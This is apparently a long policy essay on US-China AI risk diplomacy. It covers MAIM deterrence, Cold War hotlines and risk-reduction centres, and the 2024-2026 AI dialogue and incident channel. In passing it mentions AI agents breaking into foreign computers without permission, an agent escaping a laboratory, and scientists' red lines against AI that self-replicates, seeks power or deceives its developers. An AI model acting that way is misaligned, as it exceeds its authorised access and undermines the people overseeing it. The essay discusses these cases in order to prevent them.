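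The responses threatened under MAIM escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, physical strikes, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a regime may arise by default, even if governments do not endorse it.

Critics doubt that anyone could tell when to act. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that fully autonomous AI research is a red line and that deterrence can survive some vagueness. American generals, for example, have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid.

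The example helps less than they suppose because a national blackout is obvious to everyone, while a data centre may look the same from outside whether people or AI systems direct the research. The threat also covers the kind of attack that MAIM requires. Wildeford and Delaney say China has reason to hesitate before sabotaging an American AI project because the 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack.

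Sabotage might also do no more than delay an AI project. According to *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which continued more slowly.

Even reliable sabotage might not deter a state from racing. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state that stops voluntarily loses about as much as one stopped by a rival, because both lose the project. Let V be the value of success, s the chance that sabotage works, and K any further loss the state suffers if it does, such as wasted money or punishment. Racing is worth (1 − s)V − sK, and stopping is worth 0. If sabotage works 90% of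 the time, deterrence requires K to be more than V/9. For a state that expects victory to bring world dominance, a ninth of V is still enormous. MIRI concludes that the threat would probably have to extend beyond AI projects, which makes escalation more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop, since the state would have to spend money protecting its data centres and would reveal its intentions by doing so. They also say that many of the dangers critics describe come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Both points are fair, but they support MAIM more as a way to slow a determined rival than to deter one.

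MAIM also depends on communication. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to keep discussing how they would respond to particular developments, and to add data centre inspections and checks on chip locations. MIRI finds this circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they may not know when the threat should apply. Talks could avoid this problem if both sides accepted some checks before either had reason to make threats.

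Under MAIM, an accidental break-in by an AI agent could look like the first step of a sabotage campaign. Two governments that relied on threats of sabotage would therefore need an incident channel at least as much as governments that did not. They would also need a way to explain that a deliberate but limited attack was not the start of a war, although a state that had acted covertly might not want to admit the attack.

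Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience, meaning AI infrastructure that can withstand attack. This could make a first strike less tempting. But if only the country ahead in AI protected its data centres, the other might decide to strike before the work was finished, so it would help if the two sides discussed such measures in advance.

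### What has to exist before a crisis

A true warning may fail if the two sides start talking only in a crisis. On July 21, 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but Germany's foreign secretary had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering" in St Petersburg. Fearon explains that such statements had little effect because German leaders knew Russia had a reason to exaggerate its willingness to fight.

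An American or Chinese warning about AI would face the same doubt. The incident channel should therefore be working before anyone needs it, with trained staff, agreed terms and some practice. Each government should also tell the other in advance which activities it would find most threatening, with fully automated AI research high on the list. Otherwise one side could begin such an activity without knowing how the other would see it.

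Work on verification methods also needs to start early, because engineers cannot invent and test them in a week. The two countries would need ways to confirm how much computing power a project uses, or whether a data centre has stopped a training run, without exposing the model. Developing these tools commits neither country to a slowdown. *Pacing the Frontier* requested work close to this.

The United States and China can leave the exact limits until later, but they need to agree on them before one country pulls far ahead, because that country would then have much less reason to accept them. Nobody yet knows how fast automated research will go, so a cap on computing power or a fixed length for a slowdown could soon be wrong if set now. Signing early would also achieve little by itself, since a leading country with no outside check could break an early promise as easily as a late one.

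## What do nuclear hotlines and arms control show?

Direct lines between nuclear rivals worked when both sides had agreed what to report, staffed the line day and night, used it constantly and let the people on duty answer. The United States and the Soviet Union built channels of this kind during the Cold War. The United States and China have had a direct line between their leaders since 1998, but China did not answer in several crises. This history is quite useful for designing an AI incident channel, but much less useful for setting limits on AI itself.

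### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word settlement offer from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. According to Electrospaces (2012), a website about secure communications, a second, tougher message from Moscow arrived before the White House had finished its reply, and both leaders ended up communicating through the media. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its cables by telegraph runner. The ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled that his staff "could only pray" that the runner would not dawdle, in a passage quoted by Lawfare.

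Eight months later, the two governments signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that set up a direct link "for use in time of emergency". Each had to keep its end working continuously and deliver any message promptly to its head of government. The memorandum did not define an emergency or require either government to reply.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow used teleprinters. Its cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, as Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes, and a radio circuit served as a backup. Writing gave leaders time to think. Each side wrote in its own language, and the recipient translated. Each government made the encryption key tapes for the messages it would send and gave copies to the other's embassy, so neither had to reveal a code that it used elsewhere.

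Operators tested the hotline every hour, but leaders seldom needed it. Its first serious use came in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about 20 messages. On the fourth day, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and American carrier aircraft took off towards it. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin why the aircraft were flying, so that Soviet commanders would not have to guess. Neither superpower had planned the attack, but one of them was about to respond in a way that looked threatening. An AI incident could put the United States and China in a similar position and call for the same kind of message.

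### Rules for encounters at sea

A hotline between leaders could do little about the daily risks that naval captains took. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at close range, and aircraft flew low over the other side's decks. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after passing close to an American aircraft carrier.

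The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 set rules for such encounters. Ships had to keep clear of the other navy's formations, and crews could not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side. Captains used agreed signals to announce what they were about to do. Each government gave several days' notice of exercises that might endanger shipping. The agreement did not limit the size of either navy or keep it out of any part of the high seas.

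The two navies also met every year to review the past year's incidents. Officers could complain to other officers who understood seamanship, without turning each near miss into a diplomatic dispute. By most accounts, dangerous encounters became rarer, though improving relations in the early 1970s probably helped too.

AI agents could use similar agreed signals. Developers could attach a digitally signed label to their agents' network traffic, which would let a defender in Shanghai see at once that an intruder came from an American company's test. Spies would leave the label off, and so might a badly misbehaving agent, so a missing label would prove little. But a label could help clear up a simple accident before diplomats had to get involved.

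### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

John Warner, who signed the naval agreement as US Navy secretary, later became a senator and worked with fellow senator Sam Nunn on a more ambitious channel. In 1983, their working group proposed centres that would keep a 24-hour watch for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. Then, that autumn, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported five American missiles, and Soviet commanders misread a NATO exercise as possible preparation for a nuclear strike.

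*Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes how the 1987 agreement narrowed the centres' proposed role. Nunn and Warner had wanted them to discuss nuclear doctrine and help manage crises. The centres that opened in the US State Department and the Soviet defence ministry mainly exchanged fixed-format notifications required by other agreements. They exchanged 1,800 messages in their first year, about five a day.

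Staff at the American centre, the NRRC, work in three eight-hour shifts and follow written procedures, and a Russian speaker must always be on duty, according to the centre's account of its watch room. Staff at both ends test the line every two hours. The American side has two backup sites, and the connection runs over both satellites and undersea cables, according to TIME.

On September 11, 2001, the attack on the Pentagon cut the military's own link to Moscow. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, instead used the centre to tell the Russians that the United States had moved to its third-highest level of readiness because of the emergency at home, and that this was "not directed at Russia".

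In January 1995, by contrast, Norwegian scientists sent a warning by another route, and it failed. They told Russia's foreign ministry that they would launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the officers who watched the radar. The launch alarmed the officers, and President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert. He and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to authorise a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the Russian centre would have passed the notice to the right people, which is plausible because the centre was part of the defence ministry.

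They concede there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented an accidental war. Even the September 11 message is weaker evidence than it seems, because Russia might have stayed calm without it. Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone George W. Bush that day, and he offered help. There is much stronger evidence that the centres deliver messages reliably.

Most of those messages are routine. The American centre's director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov its records for 2017 to 2022, which cover traffic with Russia and other partners. These are the totals for some of the categories:

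| Agreement | What leads to a message | Messages, 2017–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| New START, on long-range nuclear weapons | Listed changes to the weapons it covers | 12,892 |
| Vienna Document, on conventional forces in Europe | Scheduled data exchanges and listed military activities | 9,342 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declarations and inspections | 864 |
| Cybersecurity measures, with Russia and within a European security body | Mostly a government's decision to raise an incident | 26 |

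The cybersecurity total is the most worrying for AI, because cyber incidents resemble AI incidents more than missile movements do. The centre handled only 26 cyber messages in six years, even though they went through the same room and the same trained staff as its other messages. Those years included NotPetya, a Russian attack that spread around the world, and SolarWinds, a Russian espionage campaign inside US government networks. Officials did use the European arrangement to report on SolarWinds, but even a good line will carry few warnings if each government decides case by case whether to send one.

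### The calls that Beijing did not take

The United States and China agreed in 1998 to set up a hotline between their leaders, but American calls on it went unanswered during two later crises, according to Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Washington said the bombing was a mistake. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days after their emergency landing.

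A separate telephone link between the defence ministries dates from 2008. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. Elmgren and Koh add that a call on the link needs 48 hours' notice, so it would be slow even if both sides wanted to talk.

Regular meetings have done somewhat better. In 1998, the two militaries also agreed to hold consultations on safety at sea, but they did not settle detailed rules for encounters until 2014. The consultations did not prevent the EP-3 collision. China cancelled them in 2022 after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they resumed in 2024. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren still take them as a model for AI, arguing that the two countries can sustain talks that are regular,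 narrow and useful to both. That is a fair reading of nearly three decades of meetings. But because China may suspend the talks during a dispute, they are better suited to reviewing past incidents than to containing new ones.

One explanation for the silence is that Chinese officials cannot speak until the leadership has settled its position. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe a government unused to routine communication without constant supervision from above. Another is that China refuses to talk as a way of sending a message. Elmgren and Koh read the 2022 cancellations as retaliation, and in 2023 China's defence ministry said that shooting down the balloon had not created a proper atmosphere for talks. Chinese strategists also argue that safer encounters would encourage the United States to fly more surveillance missions near China.

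These habits can change. Since the 1990s, China has exchanged military data with Russia and three Central Asian states under border agreements, and it also has an agreement with Russia to give notice of missile launches. China evidently accepts routine notification when it sees a benefit. A call about AI therefore probably has the best chance of being answered if it concerns a problem that Beijing fears as much as Washington does, such as criminals stealing a powerful model.

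### What an AI channel would need

The September agreement did not define what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two governments lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The 26 cybersecurity messages support LaRoche's point. Officials who may decide for themselves what is serious will often give no notice.

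Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected action that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Their definition would cover an attack on a power grid but probably not a break-in like the one at Medicare, which Beijing might take for espionage because the intruder did no damage.

A better test would be whether the other government could mistake the event for a deliberate act. Washington and Moscow already apply this test to missiles. Under a 1988 agreement, each tells the other at least a day before launching a long-range ballistic missile. A test launch normally harms nobody, but it can look like the start of a war. For AI, the two countries could agree to report whenever an agent run by one of their companies enters a computer in the other country without permission, regardless of the damage. For a short list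 of systems, such as military command networks, they could agree to report attempted entries too. Engineers can check facts like these more quickly than they can judge how serious an incident is.

Both sides would also need people on duty at all hours. American and Chinese security experts warned in September that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave leaders only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). A line that needs 48 hours' notice would be useless then. Each desk would need someone fluent in the other language and someone who can interpret an AI agent's activity records. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. Allowing for holidays and illness, two posts would take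 about ten people in each country, a trivial cost for either government.

Frequent tests would show whether the line still worked. If it failed at a random moment, staff who tested it every two hours would notice after an hour on average, while staff who tested it once a month would take about two weeks. But tests would not teach anyone how to read a technical report under pressure, which is why Elmgren and Koh recommend regular non-emergency exchanges. Notices of forthcoming open-weight releases would be a good start. A day's warning would give the other country time to prepare its defences and would reveal little beyond what the release would soon make public.

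The duty officers must also be able to act without waiting for a minister. Gottemoeller and Zhukov say that the nuclear centres' notifications are in effect authorised in advance, because governments have already negotiated the formats. An AI warning could work the same way, with a fixed form for the known facts. A Chinese officer could acknowledge such a message during a dispute over Taiwan without taking a political position.

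Elmgren and Koh propose housing the channel in civilian agencies, since military contacts tend to be among the first that China cuts. They suggest the State Department and CAISI on the American side, and the foreign ministry and the internet regulator on the Chinese side. This makes sense, but in the 1995 rocket scare Norway's warning also went to a foreign ministry, which did not pass it on. Russia's nuclear centre, which belongs to its defence ministry, has stayed in contact with Washington throughout the war in Ukraine. A civilian AI desk would therefore need a military officer on its staff or a direct line to one. The American nuclear centre already combines civilian and military staff, with a State Department director and a deputy from the armed forces.

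### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

Governments own nuclear weapons and the information about them, so an American officer who reports a missile launch works for the government that launches the missile. With AI, the first person to notice a problem is likely to work for a company. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) argues that copying the nuclear centres would be pointless unless each state also regulates its AI companies and holds them accountable.

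China may be better prepared in this respect. In July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Chinese officials treat AI incidents as a possible source of catastrophe, as they do epidemics and natural disasters, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) finds the country's preparations for an AI emergency underdeveloped. The American licensing system may include a similar duty to report, but its terms are secret.

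Al-Sayed also worries that a channel between states would draw attention away from the developers whose carelessness caused the accident. This resembles the Chinese complaint about surveillance flights, since people might take less care to avoid accidents if they had a convenient way to explain them. Governments could reduce that risk by publicly disclosing each incident once it was over, or by fining companies that report late.

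Software is also much harder to count than missiles. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year, and inspectors could check a missile against the declared figure. The parameters of a large AI model might fill one terabyte, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in about 13 minutes, and the copy would work as well as the original. An inspector who found one copy would learn nothing about how many others existed. The chips that run a model are easier to find, because they fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity, but hospitals, banks and schools use them too. Giving up computing power could therefore slow much of a country's economy, while giving up a warhead does not harm its civilians.

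These differences are a serious problem for anyone trying to copy the treaties that cut nuclear arsenals. They matter less for a warning about an incident, which doesn't require knowing how many copies of a model exist.

A government can't use a warning line to report a dangerous mistake it doesn't know it has made, though. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises a CNN story, based on unnamed sources, about such a mistake. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American military analyst asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo, and it wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to write this up as a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were already preparing to board the ship when officials checked the underlying evidence, and only then did they discover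 the error and stop the operation.

The false missile alarm of 1983 ended in much the same way, when a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted his computers' warning and chose not to escalate. The hotline was 20 years old by then, but it played no part. An incident channel therefore cannot replace checks inside each military, especially on intelligence that AI has helped to write.

### Contact before verification

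The early nuclear channels involved no verification, which makes them a good reply to critics of talks with China, who often object that nobody can verify what the other side does with its AI. The hotline let leaders send each other messages, which the recipient was free to disbelieve. Kennedy's White House (1963) described it as "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that broader agreements would follow. Within weeks, Washington and Moscow agreed, with British help, to ban most nuclear tests. They began to limit their long-range nuclear weapons only in the early 1970s, as the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) records, and they did not accept extensive inspections of each other's missile sites until 1987.

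Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, applies the same reasoning to the AI channel and thinks people should judge it as a confidence-building measure, not as arms control. By that standard, the lack of verification is no reason to reject it.

The sequence of events does not prove that the hotline led to the later treaties, since the fright over Cuba may have produced both. The Risk Reduction Centers also fit the argument less well than the hotline does, because much of their traffic came from treaties. After Russia suspended New START in 2023, TIME reported that officials expected that year's Russian notifications to fall below a tenth of the 2019 total. An AI channel would begin without any such treaty to generate traffic.

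The US and China could fill that gap with an agreement like the 1988 US–Soviet one on notifying each other of missile launches. That agreement gives staff on each side a regular reason to write to each other, without setting limits or providing for inspections. Russia kept sending launch notices after it stopped sending its New START data in 2023.

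## What have the two sides agreed and done so far?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open an incident channel, but neither had published rules for the channel or named the people who would run it. Their officials had held two announced rounds of talks on AI, one in Geneva in May 2024 and one alongside trade negotiations in New York in September 2026. A third round was due in November, but searches of English-language news found no record that it took place.

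### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI at their summit near San Francisco in November 2023, and delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the other delegation. China's science ministry, economic planners, internet regulator and industry ministry supported it, but the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI rules did not lead it.

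The Americans treated the meeting as a way to manage particular dangers. In Geopolitechs' reading, the Chinese saw it as more like the two countries' earlier climate talks, a technical discussion that also helped stabilize the wider relationship. An American expert who wanted to compare model-testing methods therefore faced a delegation led by an official whose main job was relations with the United States.

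In separate accounts published afterwards, the US called the talks "candid and constructive", and China called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The talks produced no joint statement, project or set of rules. The Americans had complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese had complained about American restrictions such as the export controls on AI chips. They also disagreed about who should write global rules. Beijing wanted the United Nations at the centre, while Washington spoke only of building "global consensus".

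The two countries cooperated better at the United Nations, where each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI in 2024. That August, they agreed in principle to a second round of the Geneva talks, but Biden left office in January 2025 without holding one.

Biden and Xi reached one substantive understanding. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the point in their summaries of the meeting. Geopolitechs calls this the first time the two countries' leaders had confirmed in formal language that AI should not decide on nuclear strikes by itself.

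The Lima understanding required no change in US policy, since the US nuclear policy of 2022 already required a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. It also left a large gap. An AI system could filter the radar data, report that missiles are on their way and recommend a launch, with four minutes for a president to approve it. That would satisfy the Lima wording because a human made the decision, even though the president knew only what the system had shown. To close that gap, the two countries would have to discuss their warning systems, which both keep secret.

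### What restarted the talks

After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration showed little interest in reviving the Geneva talks. Geopolitechs notes that when American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI, they mostly argued over chips and computing power.

That changed in May 2026, when Trump went to Beijing, the first visit by a US president since 2017. On May 19, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had published a *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit two days earlier, but when Guo spoke, Washington had still not formally announced the dialogue. Its public confirmation came from television interviews.

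In one of them, on CNBC, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent linked the talks to the speed of recent progress. He called Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its skill at hacking, a "step function jump" and expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google within months. He said the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". Before the summit, Geopolitechs had asked in a headline whether Mythos was restarting the dialogue.

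Mythos probably helped bring about the talks. If criminals stole a model that can find and exploit software flaws, it would threaten Chinese banks as much as American ones, so both governments had a reason to talk that did not depend on trust. But in the same interview Bessent gave another reason, that America was comfortably ahead and could therefore risk talking. Guo spoke of improving the governance of AI for "the common welfare of the international community", a much broader purpose than keeping a few models from people who would misuse them. He did not mention Mythos or criminals.

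Trump expressed mixed views on guardrails, telling Fox News that it was "a little hard" to propose them to a competitor, and then that "we want to have some guardrails". In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists whom Stanford's DigiChina project consulted after the visit were also unsure how promising the new channels were.

### A dialogue run by trade negotiators

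The two sides held no official AI session for the next four months. Then, on September 20, the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York to discuss trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence at the end. Bessent concentrated on the incident channel. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

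Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their "first dialogue on AI" under their trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The two governments had already held their first AI dialogue in Geneva, so the ministry meant the first in a new series. It also said follow-up work would continue under the same mechanism.

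Responsibility for the AI dialogue moved from diplomats and national security staff in 2024 to trade negotiators in 2026. Bessent and He are far more senior than the officials who went to Geneva, meet often (the New York talks were their teams' eighth round), and can take a proposal straight to their presidents. But finance and commerce officials don't test AI models or answer for cyber operations, and a dispute over soybean trade could now delay talks about runaway AI agents.

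### The September texts

Xi's state visit to Washington ran from September 23 to 25. Late on the last evening, the White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the results. About six hours later, China's state news agency Xinhua published *Urgent* (2026), a four-paragraph bulletin. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, also released a text that day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and State Council versions side by side.

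| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
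| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The sentences match so closely that officials must have negotiated them together. That makes the remaining differences more interesting, because somebody probably noticed and accepted them.

The most obvious difference between the American and Chinese texts is the name they use for the technology. The White House said that both countries had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text does not use that term, and neither did the Chinese account of the leaders' next meeting in November. Perhaps Beijing agreed only that Washington could use it, or perhaps the White House overstated what Xi had accepted. For now the two names refer to the same technology. But if a later administration returned to the researchers' meaning of superintelligence, the American text would describe a dialogue about systems that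 mostly do not exist yet, while the Chinese text would still cover the chatbots and agents already in use.

The deadlines in the two texts also differ more than they appear to. A meeting on October 20 would have met the American deadline but missed the Chinese one, while one on November 25 would have met the Chinese deadline and, only if "by" is read loosely, the American one. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, even though the dialogue is new, because the trade negotiators had already counted their New York session as the first.

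The agreed wording on the channel is vaguer than the American proposal, which called for alerts about national security threats. It covers "incidents" of any size and does not specify who reports them, how fast or to whom, or whether military systems count. The two governments separately agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), so they may have meant to keep the two channels apart.

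The two governments then publicly described the dialogue in different terms. Beijing called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. In May, Guo had presented the dialogue as part of improving AI governance worldwide, so Kratsios was ruling out roughly the purpose that the Chinese foreign ministry had given for it.

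### Bessent's speech of November 10

Bessent gave the fullest official account of the plan in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and he described three pieces of work.

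One was the incident channel, through which, according to EconoTimes, either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. This gives the duty to warn to the country a model comes from, which works well for an agent that escapes from an American laboratory but less well for open-weight models. If a gang in a third country attacked an American hospital with a modified copy of a Chinese model, China would have the duty to warn, but possibly nobody there would know about the attack before the hospital did.

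Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release. American testers have reason to want this because the leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights and cannot withdraw them afterwards. But exchanging methods would not oblige either country to use them. A Chinese regulator could learn how CAISI measures hacking skill and still approve a model that scores highly on that measure without breaking any promise.

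The last was human oversight, or "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". It is the easiest of the three to agree to and the hardest to check, because almost any system with a human approval step would qualify.

Bessent also said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue. He spoke of all this work in the future tense, which suggests that no session had taken place in October.

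### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on November 19, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent.

Several accounts of the AI part of the conversation came out within two days, and they are not entirely consistent. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not list this among the things the two sides agreed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi both thought it good to have "at least minimum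 guardrails" but had not discussed how to define them. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump told the summit he opposed global rules that might control the technology.

Bessent made the largest claim on November 20, when he told CNBC after returning from Shenzhen that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip. His words, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), describe at least two different agreements. He said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and at another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

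The broader rule would forbid things that both militaries probably do already, while the narrower one would forbid almost nothing that either is likely to try soon. For example, a ship's gun that uses AI to shoot down incoming missiles, without a sailor's approval because there is no time to wait for it, would break the broader rule but not the narrower one. So would a program that reroutes supply trucks.

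As described, the 2026 understanding goes well beyond Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Both governments included the Lima point in their 2024 summaries, whereas the 2026 understanding rests on one American official's television interview, and the Chinese account of the meeting does not mention military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November 28 neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with what Bessent described, but also with a much weaker commitment. Until Beijing confirms the agreement, it is safest to say only that Washington says there is one.

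### The November round

On November 17, EconoTimes still described the talks as due. No English-language source after that date reports a separate session of the dialogue. Chinese-language sources may contain more information, and the two governments may have met without announcing it.

The lack of any announcement is some evidence that the two sides did not hold the November round, because they have publicised these talks before. Both published accounts of the Geneva meeting, and the Chinese commerce ministry announced the New York session within four days, although the session was only one item in a round of trade talks. A government that had kept its promise to hold a November round would have little reason to hide it.

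Alternatively, the leaders' own meeting may have replaced the session. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarised Bessent's plan as "a new Shenzhen dialogue" on superintelligence, and the leaders did discuss AI there. If that was the November exchange, it was a poor substitute, because the two presidents did not get as far as defining "minimum", let alone comparing testing methods or settling who would take calls between the governments.

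The round may also have been delayed, as the second Geneva round was. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and an announcement could come then. A delay of a few weeks would matter little in itself. The incident channel is more urgent, because hacking cases like the summer's could happen again at any time and there is no public sign yet that either government has assigned it a desk or a duty officer.

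### Fourteen rounds at Brookings and Tsinghua

Officials held two rounds of talks in two and a half years, while private experts met far more often. The Brookings–Tsinghua series alone has averaged about two rounds a year, continuing through a pandemic and two changes of US president. In its early years, John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the two sides. Both knew many of the people who could commit their governments, though they could not do so themselves.

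Much of the work has been on terminology. For example, an American officer might take "human control" to mean that a person approves each strike, while a Chinese officer might take it to mean that a person approved the mission that morning. Both could sign a promise to keep human control and then accuse each other of breaking it. A shared glossary reveals this disagreement before anyone signs, although it does not remove it.

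The participants have also sorted military uses of AI into tiers of risk to decide what to discuss first. A program that predicts when a truck needs new brakes can fail without anyone abroad noticing, but one mistake by a program that identifies incoming missiles could start a war. If the two governments accept the same ranking, they can set aside the low-risk uses and spend their time on the most dangerous ones.

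The experts also take part in scenario exercises, in which they receive an invented crisis and explain how their own government would probably interpret each move. The crisis might be that an American drone fires on a Chinese patrol boat and Washington blames its software. The exercise is useful because the Chinese participants can explain whether anyone in Beijing would believe that and what proof they would ask for. Its weakness is that former officials and professors are guessing how people would act when frightened, tired and short of information.

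### The scientists' statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meetings where senior computer scientists and governance experts, mostly from China and the West, try to agree on a public statement. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

| Date | Place | What the participants called for |
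|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | Registration of the most capable models, and a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| March 2024 | Beijing | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without approval, seeks power, helps build weapons of mass destruction, launches serious cyberattacks or deceives its developers |
| September 2024 | Venice | Emergency agreements between national safety authorities, including incident reporting, and research on verification |
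| July 2025 | Shanghai | Safety assurances from developers before deployment, and red lines that others can verify |

These statements are much more specific than anything the two governments have signed, partly because the signatories give up nothing by signing. A professor who endorses a red line on self-improvement does not have to stop a company from crossing it. Still, several of China's most prominent scientists have signed, which settles the question, often disputed in Washington, of whether any serious Chinese scientists worry about losing control of AI.

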